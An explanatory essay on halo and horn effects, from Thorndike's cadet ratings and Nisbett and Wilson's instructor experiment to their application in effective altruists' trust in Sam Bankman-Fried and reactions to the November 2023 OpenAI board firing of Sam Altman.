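# Halo effects in judging AI labs, their leaders and safety-branded institutions

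## What is a halo effect, and when is it a mistake?

A halo effect is the tendency of a favourable general impression to raise judgments of separate, specific traits. Suppose an investor reads that a founder built a billion-dollar company in three years, and concludes that the founder must be honest with customers' money. The news contained almost nothing about honesty, so the investor's conclusion was based on admiration. The same error with an unfavourable impression is called the horn effect, as when someone who finds a founder repellent decides, on no further evidence, that the founder's product must be bad.

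Both errors are easy to make about AI labs because outsiders can check so little. "The model is safe" and "the chief executive was candid with the board" are specific claims, meaning that someone could check them on their own evidence, but few people are in a position to do so. It is much easier to have an opinion of the lab, its founder or the movement behind it. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, comes up often in these disputes and is a major source of money and staff for AI safety. Its members' trust in the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried is often discussed as a possible halo effect.

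### The cadets and the Belgian instructor

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a paper on how US Army officers rated their men. The Army's scale had separate headings for traits such as intelligence, physique, leadership and character. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's marks for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (At 0, one mark would not help predict the other, and at 1 it would predict it exactly.) When eight judges rated the men, marks for general ability for officer work correlated with those for flying ability at 0.67 on average. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the cadets' actual traits. The 0.51 is the hardest to believe, since there is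 little reason to expect intelligent cadets to be that much fitter.

Correlations between ratings can't prove a halo effect on their own, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) explained in *The Halo Effect*. Imagine a college footballer who likes hearty men and finds brawn handsome, and a drama student who likes wit and a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgment influenced the other. A correlation also can't show which trait influenced the judgment of the other. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* repeats a popular version of Thorndike's study in which officers used looks to judge men they did not know. Thorndike's table of correlations couldn't establish that even if it were true.

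In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute interview with a college instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a marked accent. Each student saw one of two versions, in which the same man answered the same questions. In the warm version, he enjoyed class discussion and respected his students. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading.

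On an eight-point scale of liking, the instructor averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were meant to be the same in both versions. Large majorities found his appearance and mannerisms appealing in the warm version and irritating in the cold one. About half the warm group liked his accent, while nearly everyone in the cold group found it grating.

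He may have smiled more when he was playing warm. To check, Nisbett and Wilson played the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions. This suggests that he looked and moved much the same in both, but 34 people is a small sample for showing that there was no difference, and a silent tape can't test whether his accent changed. The experiment also had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from warmth raising the ratings (halo) and how much from coldness lowering them (horn).

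The students' beliefs about their own judgment matter more for the cases in this report. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether liking the instructor had affected their ratings of his looks, manner and accent, and most said no. They asked others whether those traits had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said the traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of the traits. One student protested, "I made my judgment about his appearance and then I stuck with it."

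If people have this little insight into what swayed them, their own accounts are weak evidence for or against a halo effect. A supporter who denies that a founder's fame swayed them may be mistaken, and so may a former supporter who admits it after a scandal, when hindsight makes the account even less reliable. Most of the public evidence on Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board and Anthropic consists of such denials and admissions.

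The students in this experiment were rating how appealing they found a man's accent, which is different from judging whether a claim such as "customer deposits are safe" is true. Liking the man might properly change how his accent struck them. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes closer to a judgment on the merits. Male students marked an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor.

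Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak version of the effect, in which people use a general impression to guess at traits they know nothing about, from a strong version, in which the impression changes their view of something they can observe directly. Their result supports the strong version. The weak version is probably enough to explain most outside opinion about AI companies, because outsiders can seldom observe the relevant facts.

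### True and illusory halo

It can still be rational to infer one trait from another, because some good qualities do go together. The agreement between trait ratings that reflects this real correlation is *true halo*. Any agreement beyond it is *illusory halo*, and only this part is an error.

Take achievement and integrity, and suppose that among founders the two correlate at 0.2. (The number is for illustration; nobody knows the real one.) If both traits are in standard deviations, the usual unit of distance from the average, the best straight-line estimate of one from the other is:

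expected integrity = correlation × achievement

If the correlation between achievement and integrity is 0.2, a judge can soundly infer that a founder 2 standard deviations above average in achievement will be about 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average in integrity. A judge who assumes a correlation of 0.8 expects 1.6, which is too high by 1.2 standard deviations.

The error does more damage when the judge is assessing risk. If achievement and integrity follow a joint bell curve, about 34% of founders at that level of achievement have below-average integrity. A judge who assumes a correlation of 0.8 would estimate about 0.4%, and would see little reason to ask for an audit. The horn effect is the same error in the opposite direction. For a founder 2 standard deviations below average in achievement, the judge should estimate integrity at −0.4 but instead estimates −1.6.

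Even the correct figure of 0.4 is only a starting point. Accounts, contracts and colleagues' testimony are direct evidence about integrity, and achievement should count for less as more of that evidence comes in.

People seem to be bad at making this adjustment. For *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds showed people sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between traits varied widely. The correlations in the viewers' ratings varied much less, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced reliable differences in the ratings. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) found no relationship between the size of the true halo and the size of the error. On their account, raters draw both on behaviour they remember and on a general impression, and the two processes run independently. The general impression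 influences ratings of every trait about equally, whether or not the traits really go together. If so, someone who is right to infer good products from a lab's technical skill would be just as influenced by their general impression when judging its candour.

*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* points out, however, that a general impression improves judgment of a specific trait whenever it predicts that trait, so removing it may do more harm than good. The paper also describes a case where the impression was not predictive. Talamas and colleagues asked people to rate photographs of university students, and people rated the more attractive faces higher for intelligence and academic performance, but attractiveness had no correlation with the students' actual academic performance.

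Identifying an illusory halo therefore requires knowing the true one, which researchers have found difficult. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt concluded in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) that researchers had not managed to separate true from illusory halo, and proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. The difficulty remains in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by language models and people. It reports raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between human raters' marks for different traits, and warns that these mostly reflect good essays being good in several ways at once. After a statistical correction for this, the remaining halo for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

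Those researchers had thousands of marks. No comparable data exist for trust in a particular founder or lab, so no one can calculate the illusory part in the cases that follow. The argument has to rest on what people knew and when.

### Judging a company by its results

Thorndike's raters were judging people. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* recounts a broader definition from 1934 that covers ratings of any object, so it applies to companies too.

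Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, argues that observers judge a company's leadership and culture by its financial results. In February 2005 Dell topped *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies. Two years later sales had slumped, the chief executive had left, and commentators were blaming complacency, hubris and reluctance to change. Rosenzweig replies that Dell had spent years looking for new lines of business, in storage, printers and televisions, and had kept finding ways to cut costs. He says that staying out of new fields might have been complacency, but that if Dell had leapt into software or consulting and failed, the press would have called it arrogant.

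Cisco went through the same reversal when the technology bubble burst, and so did the engineering group ABB. Rosenzweig writes in McKinsey Quarterly that ABB's critics turned on its "chaotic culture" and "arrogant CEO" although the company had not changed much. He argues that leadership, culture and customer focus are vague and hard to measure, so people infer them from profit, which is a number. "Safety culture" is at least as vague as "corporate culture", and a lab's valuation or leaderboard rank is as easy to read as profit.

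One could object that "had not changed much" is itself a judgment Rosenzweig made afterwards. Companies do decay, sometimes because of complacency. His statistics don't fully settle the question either. The bestseller *In Search of Excellence* (1982) drew its lessons from 43 outstanding companies. Only a third of them beat the stock market over the next five years, and of the 35 with profit data, 30 became less profitable. That fits the idea that people saw virtues in these companies because their results were good. But any group chosen at its peak will tend to decline, as Rosenzweig acknowledges about a later study of the same type.

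The better evidence he describes is an experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. Staw told some working groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, though all had done about equally well. Members of the "successful" groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than members of the "failed" groups did. The made-up feedback changed how people described events they had taken part in.

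Recollections of a company, including insiders', therefore deserve less weight if they date from after its triumph or collapse. Collecting more of them won't help, because only random errors cancel out as the sample grows. A hundred profiles that infer a strong culture from the same share price all make the same error, so they add little evidence beyond the share price.

### Affective death spirals

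So far, the general impression has stayed fixed while influencing other judgments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, considered what happens if those judgments feed back into the impression. His essay *Affective Death Spirals*, on the site Read the Sequences, compares this feedback to uranium fission, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others.

An affective death spiral is a halo effect that has grown into a self-sustaining loop. It begins with a strongly pleasant thought about a leader, a cause or a theory. The halo effect makes it easier for the admirer to believe another good thing about the same object, and that belief makes the object look better still, so the next good claim is easier to accept too. The admirer also uses the idea to explain more and more events, and counts each explanation as a confirmation. They question contrary evidence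 more harshly, since it conflicts with something that now seems so well supported. All of this feels good, so the admirer looks for more.

The fission comparison makes for a simple model. Say that each favourable belief produces, on average, *k* further ones. One belief leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), for *k* below 1

At *k* = 0.5, a single good impression leads to a total of two favourable beliefs, and the process dies out. The total is 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. On Yudkowsky's account, only intense admiration reaches that threshold, while ordinary liking stays below it. An attractive person seems more honest, which perhaps makes them seem a little more attractive, and the effect stops there.

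This is a model, and nobody has measured *k* for any person or group. Yudkowsky offers the multiplication factor as a metaphor. Real admirers also run out of things to believe, and a bankruptcy or a leaked document can suddenly lower *k*. Still, in the model, a small increase in credulity near the threshold makes a large difference to the outcome, so two communities with similar habits of mind might end up with very different levels of devotion.

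Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Resist the Happy Death Spiral*, recommends weighing each further favourable claim separately, as an extra burden on the story that needs its own evidence. Probability theory supports this. If "the founder is able", "the founder is honest" and "the company is solvent" each have an 80% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all three are true is 51%. True halo would raise that figure, but never above 80%. In an affective death spiral, the admirer's confidence in the whole story rises with each added claim when it should fall. Yudkowsky did not recommend giving up admiration. Nor did he recommend hunting for faults until the good feeling goes away, which would be a search for a horn effect.

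### A test for the cases

To say that a halo effect explains someone's judgment of a lab or a leader, one has to answer four questions:

1. What was the general impression, and did it exist before the judgment?
2. Which specific claim did the person judge?
3. What evidence on that claim was available at the time?
4. Could valid inference, money, career interest or group loyalty explain the judgment as well?

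The third question is meant to prevent judging in hindsight. Evidence that came out in a later trial or investigation doesn't affect whether people were reasonable to trust someone a year earlier, unless they could have gotten it at the time by asking.

Most halo explanations are weakest on the fourth, because rival explanations predict much the same behaviour. One rival is valid inference. A good record is some evidence of good conduct, so a person who relied on it modestly, and changed their mind when direct evidence turned up, made no error even if the outcome was terrible. Money can also explain the behaviour. Someone who depends on a donor has a reason to speak well of the donor whatever they privately think, and the sign of this is a gap between what they said in public and what they said or did in private. An employee, or somebody who hopes to become one, has a similar reason to keep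 quiet about doubts. Finally, group loyalty can lead a member to defend an insider they don't much like or admire, because the attack feels like an attack on everyone in the group, even though they would condemn an outsider for the same conduct.

These motives can also work through a halo. A large gift may produce real warmth towards the giver, and that warmth may then bias the recipient's judgement of the giver. For this reason, when Nisbett and Wilson discussed rules on conflicts of interest, they advised suspicion even of virtuous and disinterested people who insist that they can judge independently.

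The same four questions apply to critics. A person who distrusts a lab may be reasoning soundly from its record, work for a competitor, or belong to a circle in which distrust is the expected view, and none of those is a horn effect. The cleanest way to isolate a halo or horn effect is to give similar people identical facts about a specific claim and vary only the general impression. Experimenters have done this with companies that have a good social record, but real events almost never allow such a controlled comparison.

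## Did a halo effect lead effective altruists to trust Sam Bankman-Fried?

FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, held customers' money while they traded digital coins. It collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and billions of dollars were missing. Bankman-Fried, who co-founded and ran it, had used the deposits to fund Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, and to pay for property, political donations and investments, while assuring customers that their money was safe. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) puts the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to effective altruist causes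 and the best-known example of "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate the income. William MacAskill, a philosopher and effective altruism's most prominent advocate, had recommended that path to him in 2013. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave effective altruist causes more than $160 million in under nine months.

### What people knew before the collapse

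Alameda began in 2017 as an EA project. Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, and EA donors supplied the first capital. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document they had prepared for the meeting, quoted in TIME's March 2023 article *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, so the managers left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

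According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead (who later ran the Future Fund) and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, three of EA's leading figures. The magazine's sources say leaders attributed the trouble to ordinary startup squabbles or called it "he said-she said". One person complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Most of these sources were anonymous and spoke after the collapse, so the planning document and the emails are better evidence.

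Nobody who gave these warnings claims to have foreseen the fraud, which prosecutors date from 2019. Ben West, who left Alameda in 2018, notes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that he and the others quit before FTX existed, so they had no first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda. They could, however, have told people about Bankman-Fried's character.

People still disagree about what the managers who left told effective altruist leaders. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict. He says he asked the investor closest to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. One commenter replied that everything on MacAskill's list was about business ability, whereas TIME's sources say Mac Aulay specifically questioned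 Bankman-Fried's honesty. West's complaint was mainly that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager. When another commenter suggested that the managers had left because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about a misplaced $4 million, West checked the agenda for the resignation meeting and found no mention of this. The managers evidently left for different reasons, so what someone heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty may have depended on which of them they asked.

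### How success answered the warnings

The people who left Alameda had expected it to fail. Instead, Alameda and FTX appeared to make a fortune, and leading venture capital firms invested. MacAskill took this to mean the critics had been mistaken or Bankman-Fried had matured. At least one critic thought so too. In a private comment after the collapse, this former employee recalled that Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won on our biggest concrete disagreements", and said that continuing to speak badly of him would have felt like failing to learn from events.

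This is where a halo effect seems most likely. The critics had said that the firm would fail and that its head was dishonest. FTX's apparent success was strong evidence against the forecast of failure, but weak evidence that he was honest. Suppose that in 2018 someone thought it 50% likely that Bankman-Fried was seriously dishonest, and that an honest founder is twice as likely as a dishonest one to build a company like FTX. The success should then have lowered that probability to 33%. A drop to 5% would require honest founders to be 19 times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but it's hard to believe that honesty helps that much in an unregulated industry, where a founder can buy a lot of apparent success with other people's deposits.

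MacAskill did have other evidence. The investor he had consulted kept money in Alameda, though less than before. Former employees with grievances advised the Future Fund or accepted grants from it, and some held a large part of their savings on FTX. A commenter called huw found this evidence meaningless, because people who stayed on good terms with FTX stayed close to its money. That is a fair objection to the grants and advisory roles, but it doesn't explain the savings, because people don't usually risk their savings to please a donor. The former employees who kept savings there probably believed that FTX was safe. But if they believed it because FTX was doing so well, they were making the same inference as MacAskill, and their agreement should have added little to his confidence.

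There may also have been a horn effect. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some EA leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA. If they discounted her warnings about Bankman-Fried for that reason, their dislike of her helped him in the same way that admiration for him would have.

### The two self-diagnoses

In reflections written mostly in January 2023, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought the halo effect had biased him, along with a wish to see EA "winning" and a prior belief that effective altruists were unusually competent. He had also treated financial success as evidence of competence, and said he would stop doing so.

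MacAskill wrote in April 2024 that there had been "a crazy halo effect around Sam" and that it must have influenced him. Before he agreed to advise the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor with no connection to EA what they thought of Bankman-Fried. The investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill now warns against assuming that people dedicated to helping others also have integrity. He admits he was too quick to trust anyone who seemed to be on "the EA team".

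Both men were explaining a disaster after the fact, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with students showed how poorly people know what swayed them. It's also less embarrassing to confess to a halo effect than to having wanted a donor's money. But one piece of evidence predates the collapse. In 2022 MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, and offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. In messages quoted by TIME, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was "Very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well." Musk had asked whether Bankman-Fried was reliable, and the only reason MacAskill gave was his devotion to a cause. People are generous when they make introductions, so one text can't prove much, but it's a clear example of the inference that MacAskill later warned against.

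### Outsiders trusted him too

People outside EA also seem to have trusted Bankman-Fried. Professional investors put money into FTX, and celebrities advertised it. This is some evidence against a halo peculiar to EA, which should have made effective altruists trust him more than other people did. MacAskill reports that in March 2022, the pooled forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. Some of those forecasters may have been effective altruists, so the forecast may not reflect only outsiders' views.

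At least one person in EA circles was more worried than the forecasters. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jonas V recalled predicting a 10% annual risk that FTX would collapse without customers losing their money. He then checked his records, which showed that he had put the risk to customer funds at 10% in November 2021 and lowered it to 5% in March 2022. He had been thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. His 5% was a little under four times the forecasters' 1.3%, so the collapse is modest evidence that he was the better forecaster.

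Someone could even dislike Bankman-Fried and still leave money with him. A commenter on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX*, posted days after the collapse, quoted a crypto trader outside EA who had said in August 2022 that Bankman-Fried "comes across a bit evil". The trader had also noticed that there was barely any divide between FTX and Alameda, yet he lost most of his savings on FTX. He probably assumed, as most customers did, that a big exchange would not spend its customers' money, since he can't have thought his deposits were safe out of admiration for Bankman-Fried's character.

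In the same discussion, one commenter argued that it was unfair to expect advisers to a charitable fund to see what professional investors had missed. Others replied that people close to the fund knew far more than investors did about Bankman-Fried's personality and the quarrel at Alameda. This reply has merit, because an adviser who had heard the warnings but still trusted him as much as an outsider did was giving them no weight. Investors are also a low standard for comparison, since venture capitalists, as MacAskill observes, often have little interest in detecting fraud.

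EA may also have contributed to the outsiders' trust. Sequoia, an FTX investor, published a profile that presented ethical behaviour as the company's competitive advantage. Its writer cited Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism and said he would rather trust Bankman-Fried with his money than people who shared the writer's own philosophy. Sequoia later took the profile down. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill acknowledged that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with his ideas, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

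So Bankman-Fried probably had two halos, one from his wealth and one from his altruism, and only the second was related to EA. Together they help explain why people stopped worrying about his honesty. They explain much less about why people believed FTX deposits were safe, since many who believed this didn't admire him.

### Would better judges of character have helped?

Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive, took part in Bankman-Fried's fraud. MacAskill says that everyone who commented on Singh's character described him as kind, thoughtful and honest. If these people knew Singh well, they weren't guessing at his honesty from his wealth or his donations, so avoiding the halo effect would not have stopped them from trusting him.

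MacAskill thinks it would have helped much more to know how badly FTX was governed. It had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. A prospective adviser or grant recipient could have asked about all three before the collapse, without having to decide whether anyone was lying. Their absence would have shown that nobody could have stopped the founders if they decided to take the money, though it would not have proved fraud, because young companies often lack such things.

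The best question to ask was probably whether FTX kept customers' money separate from Alameda's. One former employee told TIME that even in 2018 Bankman-Fried treated Alameda's money as a single pool. The commenter David Manheim pointed out that this is normal for a firm trading only with its own funds. It became dangerous once a sister company held deposits. Jonas V says he never thought to ask because he wasn't familiar with financial regulation, and a person can lack that knowledge without being influenced by a halo effect.

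### Money, careers and loyalty

Some of TIME's sources offer the simpler explanation that EA's leaders wanted Bankman-Fried's money. Organisations connected to MacAskill received about $33 million from the Future Fund. "If [Bankman-Fried] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance," said one person who had worked closely with MacAskill. More junior people had their careers to consider. An early Alameda employee said that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA discouraged people who hoped to work for EA organisations from speaking against him. Todd also noted that criticising one's own social group is hard, especially when a career might depend on it.

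If money were the whole explanation, leaders should have been more doubtful in private than in public. There is a little evidence of this. A commenter on MacAskill's post quotes a New Yorker report of a message in a Slack channel for EA leaders, in which someone warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and called this "a major PR vulnerability". That person had private doubts and treated them as a publicity problem. But MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried as warmly in a private text to Musk as he did in public. He may well have been sincere, though huw suggested that people whose salaries depend on a donor may avoid learning bad things about the donor without deciding to.

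Some of the failure had more mundane causes. Jonas V says he told one person about several worries, including reckless spending, and later found that this person had forgotten most of them. He tried to start further conversations, but people were busy or afraid to share sensitive information. He also approached CEA's community health team, which was short-staffed and, according to another commenter, mostly dealt with interpersonal problems. It seems that nobody was responsible for collecting people's concerns and considering them together.

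### The rules people drew from FTX

Todd's first rule is to apply more scrutiny when someone who feels like an ally is doing unusually well. This is sensible partly because success gives a person more power to do damage, and partly because that is when admirers feel the least need to check. The scrutiny has to involve asking for accounts and contracts, without presuming that successful allies are crooks.

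Another of Todd's rules is not to defer to someone solely because they are an effective altruist. He still thinks the typical effective altruist is more trustworthy than average, but he now acts as if they were not, because a minority (more than 1%, he estimates) are dangerous and hard to identify.

MacAskill recommends starting from governance and from how often fraud happens in similar companies. He argues that a reputation for good character is only weak reassurance, because white-collar criminals often have good reputations before they are caught. If we use Todd's 1% and suppose that acquaintances would vouch for 95% of honest people and 70% of dangerous ones, their vouching for someone lowers the chance that the person is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.7%. A functioning board would probably reduce the risk more, because it limits what a dishonest executive can get away with.

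Organizations can easily satisfy rules like these on paper. In February 2021 CEA announced that an outside firm was running background checks on everyone who gave it more than $20,000 a year. Commenters on MacAskill's post doubted that a standard check would be enough for a donor giving tens of millions, and one argued that such checks can't replace following up on warnings that insiders raise directly.

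### Judging EA and MacAskill afterwards

Todd lost confidence in EA's ability to run large practical projects, which depend on judging people well, but he did not lower his opinion of its core ideas. He had been tempted to think less of all of EA's thinking, because effective altruists had believed their judgment was unusually good and Bankman-Fried had fooled them as thoroughly as he fooled everyone else. He spared the core ideas because judging character and finances is a different skill from judging which problems matter most. He says a pandemic researcher's failure to notice a partner's affair is no reason to ignore the researcher's warnings.

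This is a good defence against a horn effect, but it doesn't address the charge that EA's ideas helped to cause the fraud. Ryan Carey, commenting on MacAskill's post, argued that most of FTX's leaders were effective altruists and were motivated to some degree by reasoning that judges acts only by their consequences. If so, the fraud is direct evidence about what some people do with those ideas. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill argued that anyone who committed fraud had "entirely abandoned" EA's principles. Deciding between these views would require knowing the executives' motives, and Bankman-Fried's own statements about his ethics are little help, given his record.

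A similar argument arose about MacAskill. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, credited him with admitting uncertainty in his first statement while others were rushing to condemn. An anonymous critic called this absurd given MacAskill's other conduct. Bensinger replied that he was judging one statement, not MacAskill's whole role in the affair, and that halo and horn effects lead people to confuse the two. He argued that once a group has decided someone is bad, its members punish anyone who says something good about that person, even if it is true. He thought the same habit had protected Bankman-Fried earlier, when people punished criticism of him instead.

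The critic replied that a statement in praise of honesty may count slightly in a stranger's favor, but if you already have strong reason to think the speaker dishonest, the same statement can count against them, because it looks like one more deception. Bensinger agreed that the logic was valid. But the argument requires independent evidence of dishonesty, and the critic said that some of theirs was confidential. Readers who couldn't see that evidence had no good reason to hold the statement against MacAskill.

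## How did reputations shape judgments of the OpenAI board crisis?

Effective altruists had been slow to act on warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried. A year after FTX collapsed, two OpenAI directors with EA ties helped fire Sam Altman, who was also a celebrated founder, and many people blamed effective altruism for that too.

A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board had a duty to humanity, not to investors, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of the six voted to do so. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

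### Five days in November

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman, who had lost his post as chairman, resigned within hours. The next day the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the firing was a response to a breakdown in communication, not to malfeasance or the company's safety practices. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

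On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. Staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the firing. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return. Of the directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

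The board's one specific claim was that Altman had not been candid with it. Most of the argument that week was about whether Altman was a great founder and whether the board was competent. But Altman could have misled the board even if he was a great founder and the directors bungled the firing.

### Judging before the evidence

On the day of the firing, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, posted that Altman was "a hero of mine" who had built a company worth $90 billion from nothing. The post doesn't prove a halo effect, because Schmidt did not say that Altman had been candid. But a company's valuation is poor evidence of whether its chief executive is candid with his directors, who had at least heard what he told them. An outsider with no other information should probably have leaned slightly towards the board, or withheld judgment.

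Other people judged the board by its associations. Three days after the firing, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the crisis with FTX's collapse. He said the two founders' shared first name was a coincidence and the real overlap was effective altruism (EA). He based this on at least two directors having ties to the movement, but admitted it was hard to know how much EA had contributed. He also described Sutskever leading staff in chants and burning a wooden effigy of a misbehaving AI, which has no bearing on whether Altman was candid. Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was an EA coup, the board had "just torched $80B of value".

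The news site Semafor said three directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to EA, and blamed the bungled firing on the movement's detachment from practical expertise. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that the evidence of D'Angelo's ties was thin. D'Angelo had worked with Dustin Moskovitz, a major EA donor, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company, but none of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Half of the people who fired Altman had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies and still held senior posts in them, so inexperience was a strange charge to make against the whole group.

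Lovely accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA, and criticised OpenAI for having claimed that no board member was an effective altruist. He also thought the movement relied too much on heroic individuals and too little on institutions. But he noted that the OpenAI crisis was the opposite of FTX, because Bankman-Fried had answered to nobody, whereas OpenAI's board had tried to hold a founder to account and failed.

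Lovely cited Altman's past to support the board's suspicions, writing that Paul Graham had removed him from the startup incubator Y Combinator in 2019 for putting his own interests first. In 2024, Graham denied that anyone had fired Altman and said Altman had only been asked to choose between two jobs. Because the Y Combinator story is disputed and concerns an earlier job, it is weak evidence about what Altman told OpenAI's board.

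Later testimony makes an EA plot look unlikely. Toner testified that a starting point for the firing was Sutskever confiding his concerns about Altman to her (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Neither Sutskever nor Murati was a known effective altruist. Sutskever also confirmed that after the firing, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Those talks took place after the vote and don't show why the directors fired Altman, though people who suspected effective altruists of wanting control can cite them.

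The directors' beliefs may still have made them more willing to act on what Sutskever told them. That would help explain the vote, but it would not make his allegations less true.

### Can good deeds answer the backlash?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to EA, complained that people now thought EA had done nothing but endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle a coup. In his reply, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), he estimated that EA had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and had persuaded farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. He also listed advances in AI safety and two seats on OpenAI's board. He thought the scandals were "comparatively minor" next to these achievements.

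Pointing to EA's work on malaria is a reasonable answer to anyone who would judge all of EA by two scandals. But that work isn't evidence of whether OpenAI's directors acted well, because preventing malaria has nothing to do with running a board.

Several readers found the list one-sided. One objected that Alexander had left out EA's role in getting OpenAI started, which many people worried about AI consider a serious mistake. The same reader noticed that the list included small successes, such as a revival of interest in forecasting, but no small scandals. The commenter elifland argued that Alexander's arithmetic failed for effective altruists who care most about AI risk. For them, saving 200,000 lives equals cutting the risk of human extinction by about 0.0025 percentage points, even if they give future generations no weight. The firing could easily have changed the risk by more than that,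 in either direction. elifland also wondered why Alexander had listed the board seats as an achievement when he later treated the directors' use of them as a blunder.

Ben West, the former Alameda employee, replied that Alexander was arguing from the premises of his critics, who cared about lives saved now. elifland mostly accepted this but thought the title implied a broader argument, since it appeared to defend EA by EA's own standards. Both have a point. The list is a good reply to the charge that EA has done nothing but harm, but a reader who trusts EA's judgment about AI companies because of it has let the malaria work influence their view of a separate question.

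### Why did the staff revolt?

The signatories of the staff letter mostly attacked the board. They wrote that the directors were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and had never provided written evidence for their allegations. The letter therefore doesn't clearly show a halo effect, in which employees admired Altman too much to believe he had misled anyone.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. According to Lovely, Altman's firing derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Those who wanted to sell had reason to want him back, whatever he had told the board.

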